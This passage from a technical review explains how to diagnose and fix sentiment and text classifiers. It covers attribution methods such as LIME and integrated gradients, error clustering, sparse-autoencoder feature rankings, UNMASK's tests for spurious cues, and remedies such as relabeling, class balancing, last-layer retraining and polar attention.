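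The 3B model's offset likely depends on the kind of text. The default cutoff would then be adequate for the validation texts but badly placed for the training texts. The training texts were not simply harder, because the 0.5B model scored 89.5% on the first sample and 90.0% on the second. The 5,000 texts in the refitting experiment must also come mostly from the training data, since the validation set has only 872.

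The length of the texts may be responsible. The commonly used training set for SST-2 includes many phrases from within reviews, while the validation set consists of whole sentences. If phrases without context shift the 3B model's margin in one direction, a single cutoff can't suit both phrases and sentences. Comparing the margins of phrases and sentences with the same label would test this. Until someone makes that comparison, the 10-point gain applies to one sample of SST-2 and should not be treated as the model's usual error.

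### What these methods have not tested on neutral text

Nearly all of these experiments use only positive and negative texts, although neutral text causes the most errors in many classifiers. Khan and colleagues used 12,810 neutral comments for denoising but excluded neutral tweets from the evaluation. Radwan included a neutral category when constructing the direction but tested the direction on SST-2, which has no neutral category.

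When Tigges and colleagues sorted words from web pages by the position of their hidden states along the sentiment direction, neutral words fell in the middle. *A Trainable Centrality Framework for Modern Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 1,000 tweets in DistilBERT, a small encoder. On a two-dimensional map, neutral tweets formed a bridge between the positive and negative ones. But this version of DistilBERT had learned to classify only positive and negative reviews, and that training did little to encourage a separate representation of neutral text.

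Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, tested whether neutral text really lies on the line between the two extremes. They used an encoder that turns each sentence into one vector, and calculated the average vector of negative, neutral and positive sentences. To see how far the neutral average lies from the line, they split the step from negative to neutral into two parts:

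k = (neutral − negative) · d

off-line part = (neutral − negative) − k d

The vector d is the unit vector from the negative average to the positive average. If the averages are (0, 0) for negative, (4, 0) for positive and (2, 1) for neutral, then d is (1, 0), k is 2, and the off-line part is (0, 1). The neutral average is halfway along the line and one unit away from it.

In literary texts, Lyngbaek and colleagues found that the three averages form a triangle and the sentences form a curved, banana-like shape. Neutral sentences therefore differ from the others in some way besides having a middling sentiment. But the researchers defined neutral as any rating within one standard deviation of the average rating, so the class includes mildly positive and negative sentences. Neutral sentences may also cover different subjects, such as places.

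If classifiers encode neutral text in a similar way, a single margin discards useful information. A factual sentence and a review that balances praise and criticism could have the same margin but lie at different distances from the line. A three-class probe could separate them, unlike two cutoffs on the margin.

None of these studies tested whether a probe can recover the neutral texts that a prompted model labels positive or negative. Llama 3.1 8B would suit this test because it misclassified about three quarters of the neutral tweets in Chen and colleagues' study. A researcher could prompt it with three labels, refit a constant for each label's score, and train a three-class probe on its hidden states. They could then compare the share of the misclassified neutral tweets that the adjusted scores and the probe each label neutral. Since the probe would also learn the annotators' standard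 for neutral, the comparison should include neutral comments from a second dataset with different annotators.

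## Finding what misclassified texts share and whether the model relies on it

Suppose a researcher wants to know why the invented classifier labeled 45 neutral texts positive. A counterfactual edit can test whether a particular word causes such errors, but the researcher first has to choose a word to test. Word attribution can suggest candidates from a single text. To look for features that many misclassified texts share, the researcher can use clustering or sparse autoencoders. The researcher then has to test whether the model relies on each candidate.

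### Scoring the words in one text

An attribution method gives each word a score for its contribution to the classifier's answer. A popular one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), four years before Ribeiro's work on CheckList. It has four steps:

1. Remove random combinations of words from the text.
2. Run the classifier on each altered version.
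3. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present.

The weight of a version is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. The coefficients of the linear model are the word scores.

For example, suppose a classifier wrongly labels "The refund arrived on Monday" negative, and LIME removes only "refund" and "Monday":

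| Words present | Probability of negative |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 |
| Only "Monday" | 0.35 |
| Only "refund" | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing "refund" lowers the probability by 0.35 when "Monday" is present and by 0.30 when it is not. If all four versions have equal weight, the score for "refund" is the average, 0.325, and the score for "Monday" is 0.075. The researcher would therefore test "refund" first.

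LIME needs only the classifier's output, so it also works on commercial systems. But the altered texts it uses are often ungrammatical, and this may itself affect the output. LIME also samples the alterations at random, so its scores can change from run to run. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this instability as well documented.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), requires access to the model. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input number changes slightly, so on its own it can miss important words. Suppose a single number x represents a word, and the negative score equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, even though the word raised the score from 0 to 1.

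Integrated gradients avoids this by following a straight line from a baseline b, such as a vector of zeros, to the actual input x:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier's output, and the integral is the average gradient along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A real word vector has hundreds of numbers, and researchers add up their attributions to get the word's score. The scores of all the words sum to F(x) − F(b), the difference in output between the text and the baseline.

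### Whether attributions reveal unknown cues

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a spurious cue in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which came from the headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects.

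They also trained an image classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including a husky in snow that the classifier had labeled a wolf. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw any explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The explanations helped, but the cue was visible in the photos, so some students could guess it without them.

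People do worse when the cue is less obvious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in image datasets and asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model that relied on one. Among people who were not warned about possible cues, the median rating was 4 for those who saw only predictions and 3 for those who saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people less willing to recommend the model but did not lead them to reject it. When people were warned, only one explanation method lowered the median to 2, and it requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance.

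Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attributions highlighted a planted cue in models that did not rely on it. In an earlier user study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants were similarly uncertain about defective models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution methods find cues that a text classifier is known to use. They added training examples in which artificial tokens determined the label. BERT trained on this data correctly classified at least 99.7% of test texts containing these tokens, compared with only 50% for BERT trained on the original data. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. In the "ordered pair" tests, the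 label depended on which of two tokens came first.

| Method, applied to BERT | SST-2, one token | SST-2, ordered pair | Toxicity, one token | Toxicity, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| LIME | 98% | 77% | 100% | 78% |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 71% | 71% | 69% | 47% |
| Integrated gradients, zeros as baseline | 29% | 31% | 41% | 47% |

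The simplest method did best, but when Bastings and colleagues applied it to an older type of neural network, it found only about half the tokens in ordered pairs. Real cues are probably harder to find than these tokens, which predicted the label perfectly. The methods can also contradict each other. In one SST-2 sentence, "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length and the lowest by LIME, so a developer who suspected that names affect the label would have learned little.

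Looking at the training data may help identify the cues a model relies on. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports a small study in which practitioners searched for a planted cue in text. They did best with a method that finds the training examples that influenced a prediction and highlights the important words in them.

Even a correct attribution explains only one prediction. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on exclamation marks to detect positive sentiment, they mean that it tends to do so in any text that contains them. To support such a claim, researchers have to look at many texts.

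### Clustering the errors

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that groups errors and names the groups. It starts with the 1% or 2% of texts with the highest loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6 as that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

SEAL clusters these texts by the similarity of their vectors from the model's last hidden layer. It makes about √(n/2) clusters for *n* texts, so 200 texts give ten. GPT-3 then names each cluster. Large clusters received vague names such as "customer reviews of products", so the researchers split them until each had fewer than 25 texts. They then measured the model's accuracy on all the evaluation texts that fit a cluster's name.

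The encoder ALBERT was 95% accurate on Yelp reviews overall, but 90% accurate on 574 reviews of clubs, 88% on 69 reviews of dentists and 72% on 11 reviews of waterfront businesses. The result for clubs is solid, because ALBERT made about 57 errors where its overall error rate would predict 29. The result for waterfront businesses is based on only three errors. About 1.5% of random groups of 11 reviews would contain at least three, so a search through many groups could easily find one. The accuracy figures for all three groups are also somewhat too low, because the researchers built the groups from errors and then counted the same errors again. New reviews would give a fairer estimate.

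The feature a group of misclassified texts is named after may not cause the errors. For example, a patient who arrives at the dentist in pain and leaves satisfied may write a positive review full of negative words, which the classifier could misread without reacting to the word "dentist". In a case study, Rajani and colleagues describe a more informative group of reviews, in which a place turned out better than the customer had expected.

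Some clusters had names such as "trashy movies" even though their reviews were labeled positive. Many of those labels were wrong and the model's predictions were right, so clustering can also reveal mislabeled data.

### Ranking internal features by the errors they accompany

SEAL puts each text in one cluster, but a text can have several features that matter. A sparse autoencoder can separate them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses one in SAEfarer, a tool for examining classifiers.

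They demonstrated it on a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. For each token, the autoencoder takes the hidden state h, a vector of 768 numbers, and computes 6,144 feature values. It keeps only the eight largest and uses them to reconstruct h:

f = the 8 largest values of Wh + b, with all others set to zero

ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only eight features can be active at once, each one ideally comes to represent a single concept. People infer the concept from the texts that activate the feature most strongly. For example, one feature responded to sports statistics and another to hostages.

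Thousands of features are too many to read through, so SAEfarer ranks them. For each feature, it builds a confusion matrix from the texts in which at least one token activates that feature. The user chooses a true label and a predicted label, and the tool sorts the features by the share of their texts that fall in the corresponding cell.

The table shows this ranking for three invented features on neutral texts that the invented classifier labeled positive. A text can activate more than one feature.

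| Feature | Texts that activate it | Of these, truly neutral | Neutral but labeled positive | Ranking score | Error rate on neutral texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| Dates and opening hours | 40 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 45% |
| Leisure | 60 | 30 | 24 | 40% | 80% |
| All texts | 300 | 100 | 45 | 15% | 45% |

The leisure feature ranks last of the three but is the most promising candidate. The dates feature scores higher only because all its texts are neutral, and the classifier mislabels them no more often than other neutral texts. The polite-phrases feature ranks first based on just four neutral texts, all labeled positive. If each had the usual 45% chance of being labeled positive, all four would be mislabeled about 4% of the time, so among thousands of features, many would show the same pattern by chance.

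A user can correct for the first problem by dividing one of SAEfarer's scores by another. For leisure, 50% of the texts are neutral and 40% are neutral but labeled positive, so the error rate on neutral texts is 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%. Requiring a minimum number of neutral texts would remove most of the results that arise by chance.

The ranking also doesn't account for how strongly a feature activates. The texts that activated one feature most strongly were all about the Space Shuttle, but a sentence in which someone "shuttled" between places also activated it weakly. Weak activations like this add unrelated texts to the confusion matrix.

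Kerrigan and colleagues had five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spend 30 minutes exploring the news classifier with SAEfarer. The students found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Some complained that features had no clear meaning or did not respond as expected to test sentences, and one said that the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool. The students also saw only snippets, so they could not always tell whether the model or the label was wrong. The pilot measured usability and did not check whether the students correctly identified the causes of errors.

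### Association and reliance

Leisure words may be common in positive training texts, common in misclassified neutral texts and easy to detect in the hidden states. The model may still not depend on them. Each finding needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cue goes with a label | Counts in the training data | The model may not have learned the association |
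| The cue goes with errors | Error rates with and without the cue | The texts may be difficult for another reason |
| The cue goes with an internal feature | Activations on texts with and without the cue | The model may not use the feature for its answer |
| The model relies on the cue | Change in output when only the cue changes | The edit may have changed something else |

Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings are correlational. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a causal test for sparse autoencoder features and applies it to a toy model. The researcher gives the model an input with a single known feature, sets the matching autoencoder feature to zero, and divides the change in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the intervention caused only general disruption. This tests an internal feature,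 so researchers still have to edit the text to learn whether the classifier relies on a cue in it.

### How UNMASK tests candidate cues

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the steps from candidate cues to a tested result. Its main example is natural language inference, where a hypothesis can follow from a premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral, which is not a sentiment label here). Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset.

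First, GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the hypothesis. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o corrects mistakes. From 5,000 examples, this process produced 625 candidates. Removing faulty code and duplicates left 172.

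Next comes a statistical test of whether each cue goes with a label. The main measure is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the cue in texts with the label / odds of the cue in other texts

Negation words appear in 31.6% of the hypotheses labeled as contradictions and, based on the published precision, in about 14% of the others. The odds are 0.316 / 0.684 = 0.46 and 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.16, so the odds ratio is nearly 3. A cue must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant when tested on 70% of the examples, then pass the same test on the remaining 30%. The researchers kept the ten cues with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

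The third step uses texts whose label doesn't match the cue, such as pairs with a negation word that are not contradictions. If the model predicts "contradiction" more often for them than for texts without the cue, the cue passes. All ten cues passed for both models. This test can mislead, because texts with a cue may be harder to classify for other reasons. A negative review that contains "brilliant" probably includes some praise, which could lead a classifier to mislabel it even if the classifier gives that word no special weight.

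In the fourth step, GPT-4o therefore rewrites each text to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The cue's code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted edit, the effect is

Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text)

The researchers count a cue as exploited if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and significant at the 1% level. In the fifth step, they use the confirmed cues to retrain the model. One full run of discovery and editing costs about $10 in language model fees.

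### Which cues the inference models relied on

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp for BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
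| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 points | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

The odds ratio did not predict reliance. Word overlap had one of the lower ratios but the largest effect, while the cue with the highest ratio was the only one that failed for both models. Although the two models had learned from the same data, three cues affected only BERT.

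The last cue's lack of a statistically significant effect is weak evidence that BERT ignores it. Its average effect was almost as large as that of negation words, but only 27 edited pairs were available, compared with 421 for negation. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from a drop of 17 points to a rise of 2. By Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so it is safer to treat the question as open than to conclude, as they do, that BERT does not rely on the cue.

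The nine confirmed cues represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length. When several cues occur in a text, the edit removes them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of each.

Imperfect edits can bias the result in either direction. In a human check of 50 accepted inference edits, five had not clearly kept the original label. If all five had changed from contradiction to neutral, and the model's probability of contradiction had correctly fallen by 80 points each time, they would lower the average by 8 points, as much as the whole effect of negation. The five were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", so the distortion is probably smaller. On the same edits, RoBERTa showed no significant effect for three cues, which would be surprising if changed labels explained most of the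 results.

The test can also underestimate a model's reliance on a cue, because an edit may remove the words the code detects but keep their meaning. In the published example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" in a sentence about Nepalese temples with "cannot" and "unknown". The code for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as gone. A model that relies on negation in general would hardly react to such an edit.

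### Retraining with the confirmed cues

Because each cue is a line of code, it can sort the training data without human annotation. With three labels, every cue gives six groups, one for each combination of a label and the presence or absence of the cue. Balancing these groups removes the association between cue and label.

For inference, the researchers measured the result on HANS, which tests whether models mistake shared words for entailment. "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI examples.

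The method behind these gains is a product of experts. A small model learns to predict the label from the cues alone, and the main model trains in combination with it, so the main model gains little from learning what the cues already predict. The best version also gave more weight to examples with rare combinations of cue and label. However, relying less on the known cues does not guarantee a better classifier. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups reduced the measured effect of the cues by 62%, but lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and brought no comparable gain on HANS.

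Last-layer retraining worked much better for toxicity. UNMASK found ten cues in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Six contained names of demographic groups and together covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the data. The researchers measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each group. The lowest of the 16 figures, known as worst-group accuracy, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labeled groups.

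UNMASK's search for cues contributed to this gain. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults, and using those words in the same retraining gave 64.8%. But when the retraining method was a product of experts, the insults did better than UNMASK's cues, with 69.3% against 66.0%. UNMASK's cues made the product-of-experts model more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight groups and less accurate on toxic ones.

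All ten toxicity cues passed the edit test for both models, but not all of them are spurious. The largest effect, a drop of about 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot", which are often a good reason to call a comment toxic. The test measures how much a model relies on a cue, but a person still has to judge whether that is justified.

### Why UNMASK found no exploited cue in sentiment

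The researchers also applied UNMASK to BERT models trained on SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical step again selected ten cues per dataset, with average odds ratios of about 5. Nearly all were lists of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Only five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough for the edit test, and none passed. The average change in probability was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

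Ravuru and Srivastava expected this outcome because sentiment words are part of what the task measures, not spurious. That alone can't explain the outcome, because insults are just as much a part of toxicity, yet they had the largest effect.

The edits explain the result better, because they had to preserve the sentiment. If "An excellent film with a moving ending" becomes "I would watch this film again tonight, and the ending made me cry," the review is still clearly positive, so a good classifier should still label it positive. The result shows that BERT can recognize sentiment without these words, but not that it ignores them when they are present.

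Measuring changes in probability also makes a word's effect hard to see. A model is usually very confident about clear reviews, especially those from its own training data, which is where UNMASK's examples come from. Suppose "excellent" adds 2 to the margin. In a clearly positive review, removing the word might lower the margin from 6 to 4. The probability of positive would then fall from 99.8% to 98.2%, a change of only 1.6 points, which is well below the 3-point threshold. In a neutral text, the same word could raise the margin from −0.5 to 1.5 and the probability from 38% to 82%. Researchers who want to detect such an effect should therefore measure changes in the margin.

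Two other results suggest that the cues were relevant. First, all eight IMDB cues had passed the screening step, so BERT predicted a cue's associated label unusually often when the true label was the opposite. The edit test may have missed this problem. For the inference task, the researchers edited only texts that had the associated label. If they did the same for sentiment, the test covered positive reviews with "excellent" but not negative ones. Second, when they erased the directions linked to the eight cues from BERT's hidden states, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They attribute the drop to a general loss of sentiment information, which fits the idea that BERT combines these words with other evidence.

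The null result also provides little evidence about cues outside the ten. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignored the text of a review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". UNMASK's final list for IMDB included no pattern for such ratings. Its code-based cues can't capture topic or style, and the experiment used only one training run of one type of model.

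Balancing the IMDB data on the eight cues and retraining the last layer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1% before. A high odds ratio was therefore not a good enough reason to retrain the model.

### Testing a cue on neutral texts

UNMASK's sentiment experiment had no neutral class, so it could not test the errors in the invented confusion matrix. A researcher could adapt the method to the 30 neutral texts that activate the leisure feature, 24 of which the classifier labeled positive.

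Each text needs two edits. One replaces the leisure word with a word from another topic, changing "The beach opens at nine" to "The office opens at nine". The other is a control that changes an unrelated word, such as "nine" to "ten". People who don't know the purpose of the study should confirm that both edited versions are still neutral. The researcher then measures the gap between the positive and neutral logits before and after each edit.

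If the leisure edits lower the gap by 1.1 on average and the control edits lower it by 0.1, the leisure words account for about 1.0 of the gap. If 14 of the 24 misclassified texts are classified as neutral after the leisure edit and two after the control edit, the cue explains roughly 12 of the errors. The other 12 need a different explanation, such as a general bias toward the positive label.

If the leisure edits have no clear effect, the researcher should check the confidence interval before dismissing the cue. An average effect of 0.1 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 rules out an effect of 1.0. If the interval runs from −1.2 to 1.4, an effect of 1.0 is still possible, and the researcher should test more texts.

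## Using the findings to repair a classifier

Counterfactual edits may show that leisure words cause a dozen of a classifier's errors. Because developers can't edit the posts that users will send, they have to change the classifier or its training data, and the right change depends on where the fault is.

| Fault | Finding that points to it | Remedy | Sign that the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
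| The decision rule has a misplaced cutoff | Moving the cutoff on labeled texts removes most of the errors | A new cutoff or calibration | Positive recall falls about as much as neutral recall rises |
| The hidden states encode a class poorly | A probe fails on new texts that people label consistently | More examples of the class and fine-tuning of the whole model | Retraining only the last layer works just as well |
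| The model relies on a spurious cue | Editing the cue changes the margin, but a control edit does not | Balanced or edited training data, a retrained last layer, or removal of features | The cue loses its effect, but the errors remain |
| The labels are wrong or inconsistent | Annotators who see neither the old label nor the model's often choose a new one | Clearer guidelines and relabeling | The retrained model makes the same errors against the new labels |

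A new cutoff is worth trying first because it takes minutes and can remove many errors, as it did for one of Khan and colleagues' models on SST-2. Masking biased heads or attaching a classifier to a middle layer can also help when the model encodes sentiment well but classifies it wrongly at the output. Other faults require new data or a change in how the model weighs its features.

### Clearer guidelines and new labels

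Annotation guidelines should define how to label cases that the word "neutral" leaves unclear, such as bad news in a factual tone, weak praise, or praise mixed with criticism. Messerschmidt, Abbas and Fridgen (2026) examined movie reviews on which language models and people disagreed, and found two main causes. In some reviews, the sentiment depends on the situation. For example, "childish" can be praise in a review for young viewers and criticism in one for adults. Other reviews contain sarcasm, double negation or similar constructions. Guidelines can resolve the first kind by specifying whose point of view annotators should take. The second kind usually has a right answer, so if people agree on it, the model needs to be fixed.

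Relabeling only the disputed texts makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose annotators reconsider the 45 neutral texts that the invented classifier labeled positive, and decide that 20 of them are positive. Accuracy rises from 69% to 76%. But if the same annotators had also reviewed the 90 texts that were positive in both the old labels and the classifier's output, they might have changed 10 of them to neutral. With both sets of changes, accuracy is 72%, and neutral recall rises from 35% to 39%. Annotators should therefore relabel a random sample of all the texts.

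The test set needs new labels too. Otherwise a model that has learned the new guidelines will lose points for following them.

### More neutral examples and balanced classes

A model that encodes neutral text poorly needs more examples of it. Even one example can help a prompted model, as it did with Gemini 1.5 Flash on German tweets. But the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of text. The RoBERTa model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on tweets did much worse on neutral Reddit comments. New examples should come from the sources the classifier will be used on.

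Class balancing changes the shares of the classes in the training data, by copying, dropping or reweighting texts. In theory, this changes the gap between the neutral and positive logits by

log(new neutral share / new positive share) − log(old neutral share / old positive share)

If neutral texts make up 5% of the data and positive texts 47.5%, giving every class the same share adds 2.25 to the gap. A text that the old classifier gave a 20% chance of being neutral and an 80% chance of being positive now gets a 70% chance of being neutral. Since the gap changes by the same amount for every text, a developer could get much the same result by shifting the neutral score without retraining. Like a shifted cutoff, class balancing will make the classifier label too many texts neutral if neutral texts really are rare where it is used.

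A developer can balance the training data by cue instead of by class. If a leisure word appears in 80 positive and 20 negative training texts, dropping 60 of the positive ones leaves 20 of each. Counterfactually augmented data avoids discarding texts. For each text, someone writes a minimally edited copy that keeps the leisure word but has the opposite sentiment, and adds it to the training data with the new label. The word then appears in 100 positive and 100 negative texts, so it no longer predicts the label.

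Another kind of edit changes the cue in a training text but keeps the label. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) cites two earlier studies that reduced gender bias by adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts.

Edited data has two weaknesses. Some edits accidentally change the correct label, as a few of UNMASK's may have done, and training on them would teach the model new errors. Edits also break only the associations that someone thought to edit. A classifier trained on edited hotel reviews may learn that "beach" is neutral but still treat "refund" as negative in shop reviews.

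### Groups that express themselves differently

Balanced data gives each group of writers equal weight, but the classifier still applies one rule to all of them. *‘Slightly disappointing’ vs. ‘worst sh** ever’* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Computational Social Science*, therefore adds a second stage. It uses Google Maps reviews from eight ethnic groups and counts one star as negative, two to four as neutral and five as positive.

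The groups' language differed most in negative reviews, and methods that ignored ethnicity often misclassified those reviews. The researchers first trained a model on balanced data, then took ethnicity into account when fine-tuning it. They report that this reduced the bias and improved overall performance.

Using a group-specific classifier requires knowing or guessing each writer's group, which may be impossible or unacceptable. The star ratings are also a rough guide to neutral text, because many four-star reviews are clearly favorable. The study is therefore better evidence about negative reviews than about neutral ones.

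### Retraining only the last layer

A model that relies on a cue may still encode the information it should be using. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) demonstrated this with an image classifier trained on pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. On test pictures that included mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. On pictures with the background replaced by plain gray, its accuracy for the worse bird type was 94%. The model could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

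Their remedy keeps all the other layers and replaces the last one:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the training data as usual.
2. Sort a separate set of labeled texts into groups by label and cue, such as neutral texts with a leisure word.
3. Keep the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Discard the old classification layer and fit a new one to the hidden states of these texts.
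5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random samples, and average the weights. The researchers did this ten times.

The new layer is a logistic regression that minimizes

average of −log p(correct label | h) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

Here h is the text's final hidden state. The second term pushes weights to zero, so the layer ignores unneeded entries in h. A larger λ makes it ignore more entries.

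The table shows BERT's results on two text datasets. In MultiNLI, an inference dataset, the cue is a negation word. In CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, the groups depend on which demographics a comment mentions. Group DRO gives more weight to the worst-performing groups throughout training, so it requires a group label for every training text.

| Method | Inference, worst group | Inference, average | Toxicity, worst group | Toxicity, average |
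|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning on a balanced subset | 68.9% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Retraining the last layer | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

Fine-tuning the whole model on a balanced subset helped much less than retraining the last layer, probably because it discards so much data. Three labels and one cue make six groups, so if the smallest has 40 texts, the balanced subset has only 240. Last-layer retraining uses the small subset only to set the last layer's weights.

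Improving results for the worst-performing group can substantially lower average accuracy. In toxicity classification, average accuracy fell by 4.9 points, which means about 49,000 more errors per million comments if the mix of comments stays the same. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the errors affect.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious cues. This susceptibility may remain because a new last layer can only reweight what the hidden states contain. If the model encodes leisure and praise in the same direction, no set of weights can separate them.

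The method also requires someone to know the cue, but *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't. Before fitting the last layer, the researchers whiten the hidden states, which means centering them, scaling them to equal variance and removing the correlations between their dimensions. A simple cue often produces large differences between hidden states, which makes the cue easy for a linear classifier to use. Whitening removes this advantage. It needs no group labels and little computation, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate repairs.

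### Keeping neutral words neutral

In *Mitigating sentimental bias via a polar attention mechanism*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2020) changed the model itself to prevent neutral words from acquiring a polarity. In their example, "express" appears in three negative training sentences about deliveries and one positive one. A classifier may learn that the word is negative and then mislabel "This express company is called FedEx."

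In their method, called polar attention, every word starts out neutral. The network uses the context to estimate s, the probability that the word stays neutral, and q, the probability that it becomes positive if it doesn't stay neutral. The word's polarity is then

(positive, neutral, negative) = ((1 − s)q, s, (1 − s)(1 − q))

Its weight in the classification is the distance between this point and fully neutral, (0, 1, 0):

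weight = (1 − s) × √(1 + q² + (1 − q)²)

If s is 0.9 and q is 0.3 for "express", its weight is 0.13. If s is 0.05 and q is 0.02 for "poor", its weight is 1.33, about ten times as much. During training, a penalty based on a sentiment dictionary makes neutral words less likely to change polarity. Words missing from the dictionary count as neutral, so the penalty could also weaken the sentiment the classifier learns for new slang.

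Yang and colleagues trained models on positive and negative reviews. They then tested the models on ordinary reviews and on neutral sentences they had written around words with a skewed distribution, such as "clooney is a hollywood actor." They counted a prediction as neutral if the model gave the positive label a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows accuracy for models trained on SST-2.

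| Model | Reviews, original | Reviews, polar attention | Neutral sentences, original | Neutral sentences, polar attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network with ordinary attention | 84.1% | 85.7% | 35.7% | 57.7% |
| BERT | 91.1% | 91.3% | 7.2% | 20.7% |
| XLNet | 91.8% | 92.0% | 8.3% | 12.7% |

The gain on neutral sentences follows from the design. If every word in a sentence has a weight near zero and the classifier was trained on balanced classes, its output should be close to 0.5. This doesn't help with a neutral review that contains both strong praise and strong criticism. The results also don't include how many positive and negative reviews scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that is less confident overall would put more neutral sentences in that range, but also more reviews that express sentiment.

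Even with polar attention, BERT recognized only about a fifth of the neutral sentences. The models had no neutral training examples, so adding some would be the obvious first repair.

### Switching off features by hand

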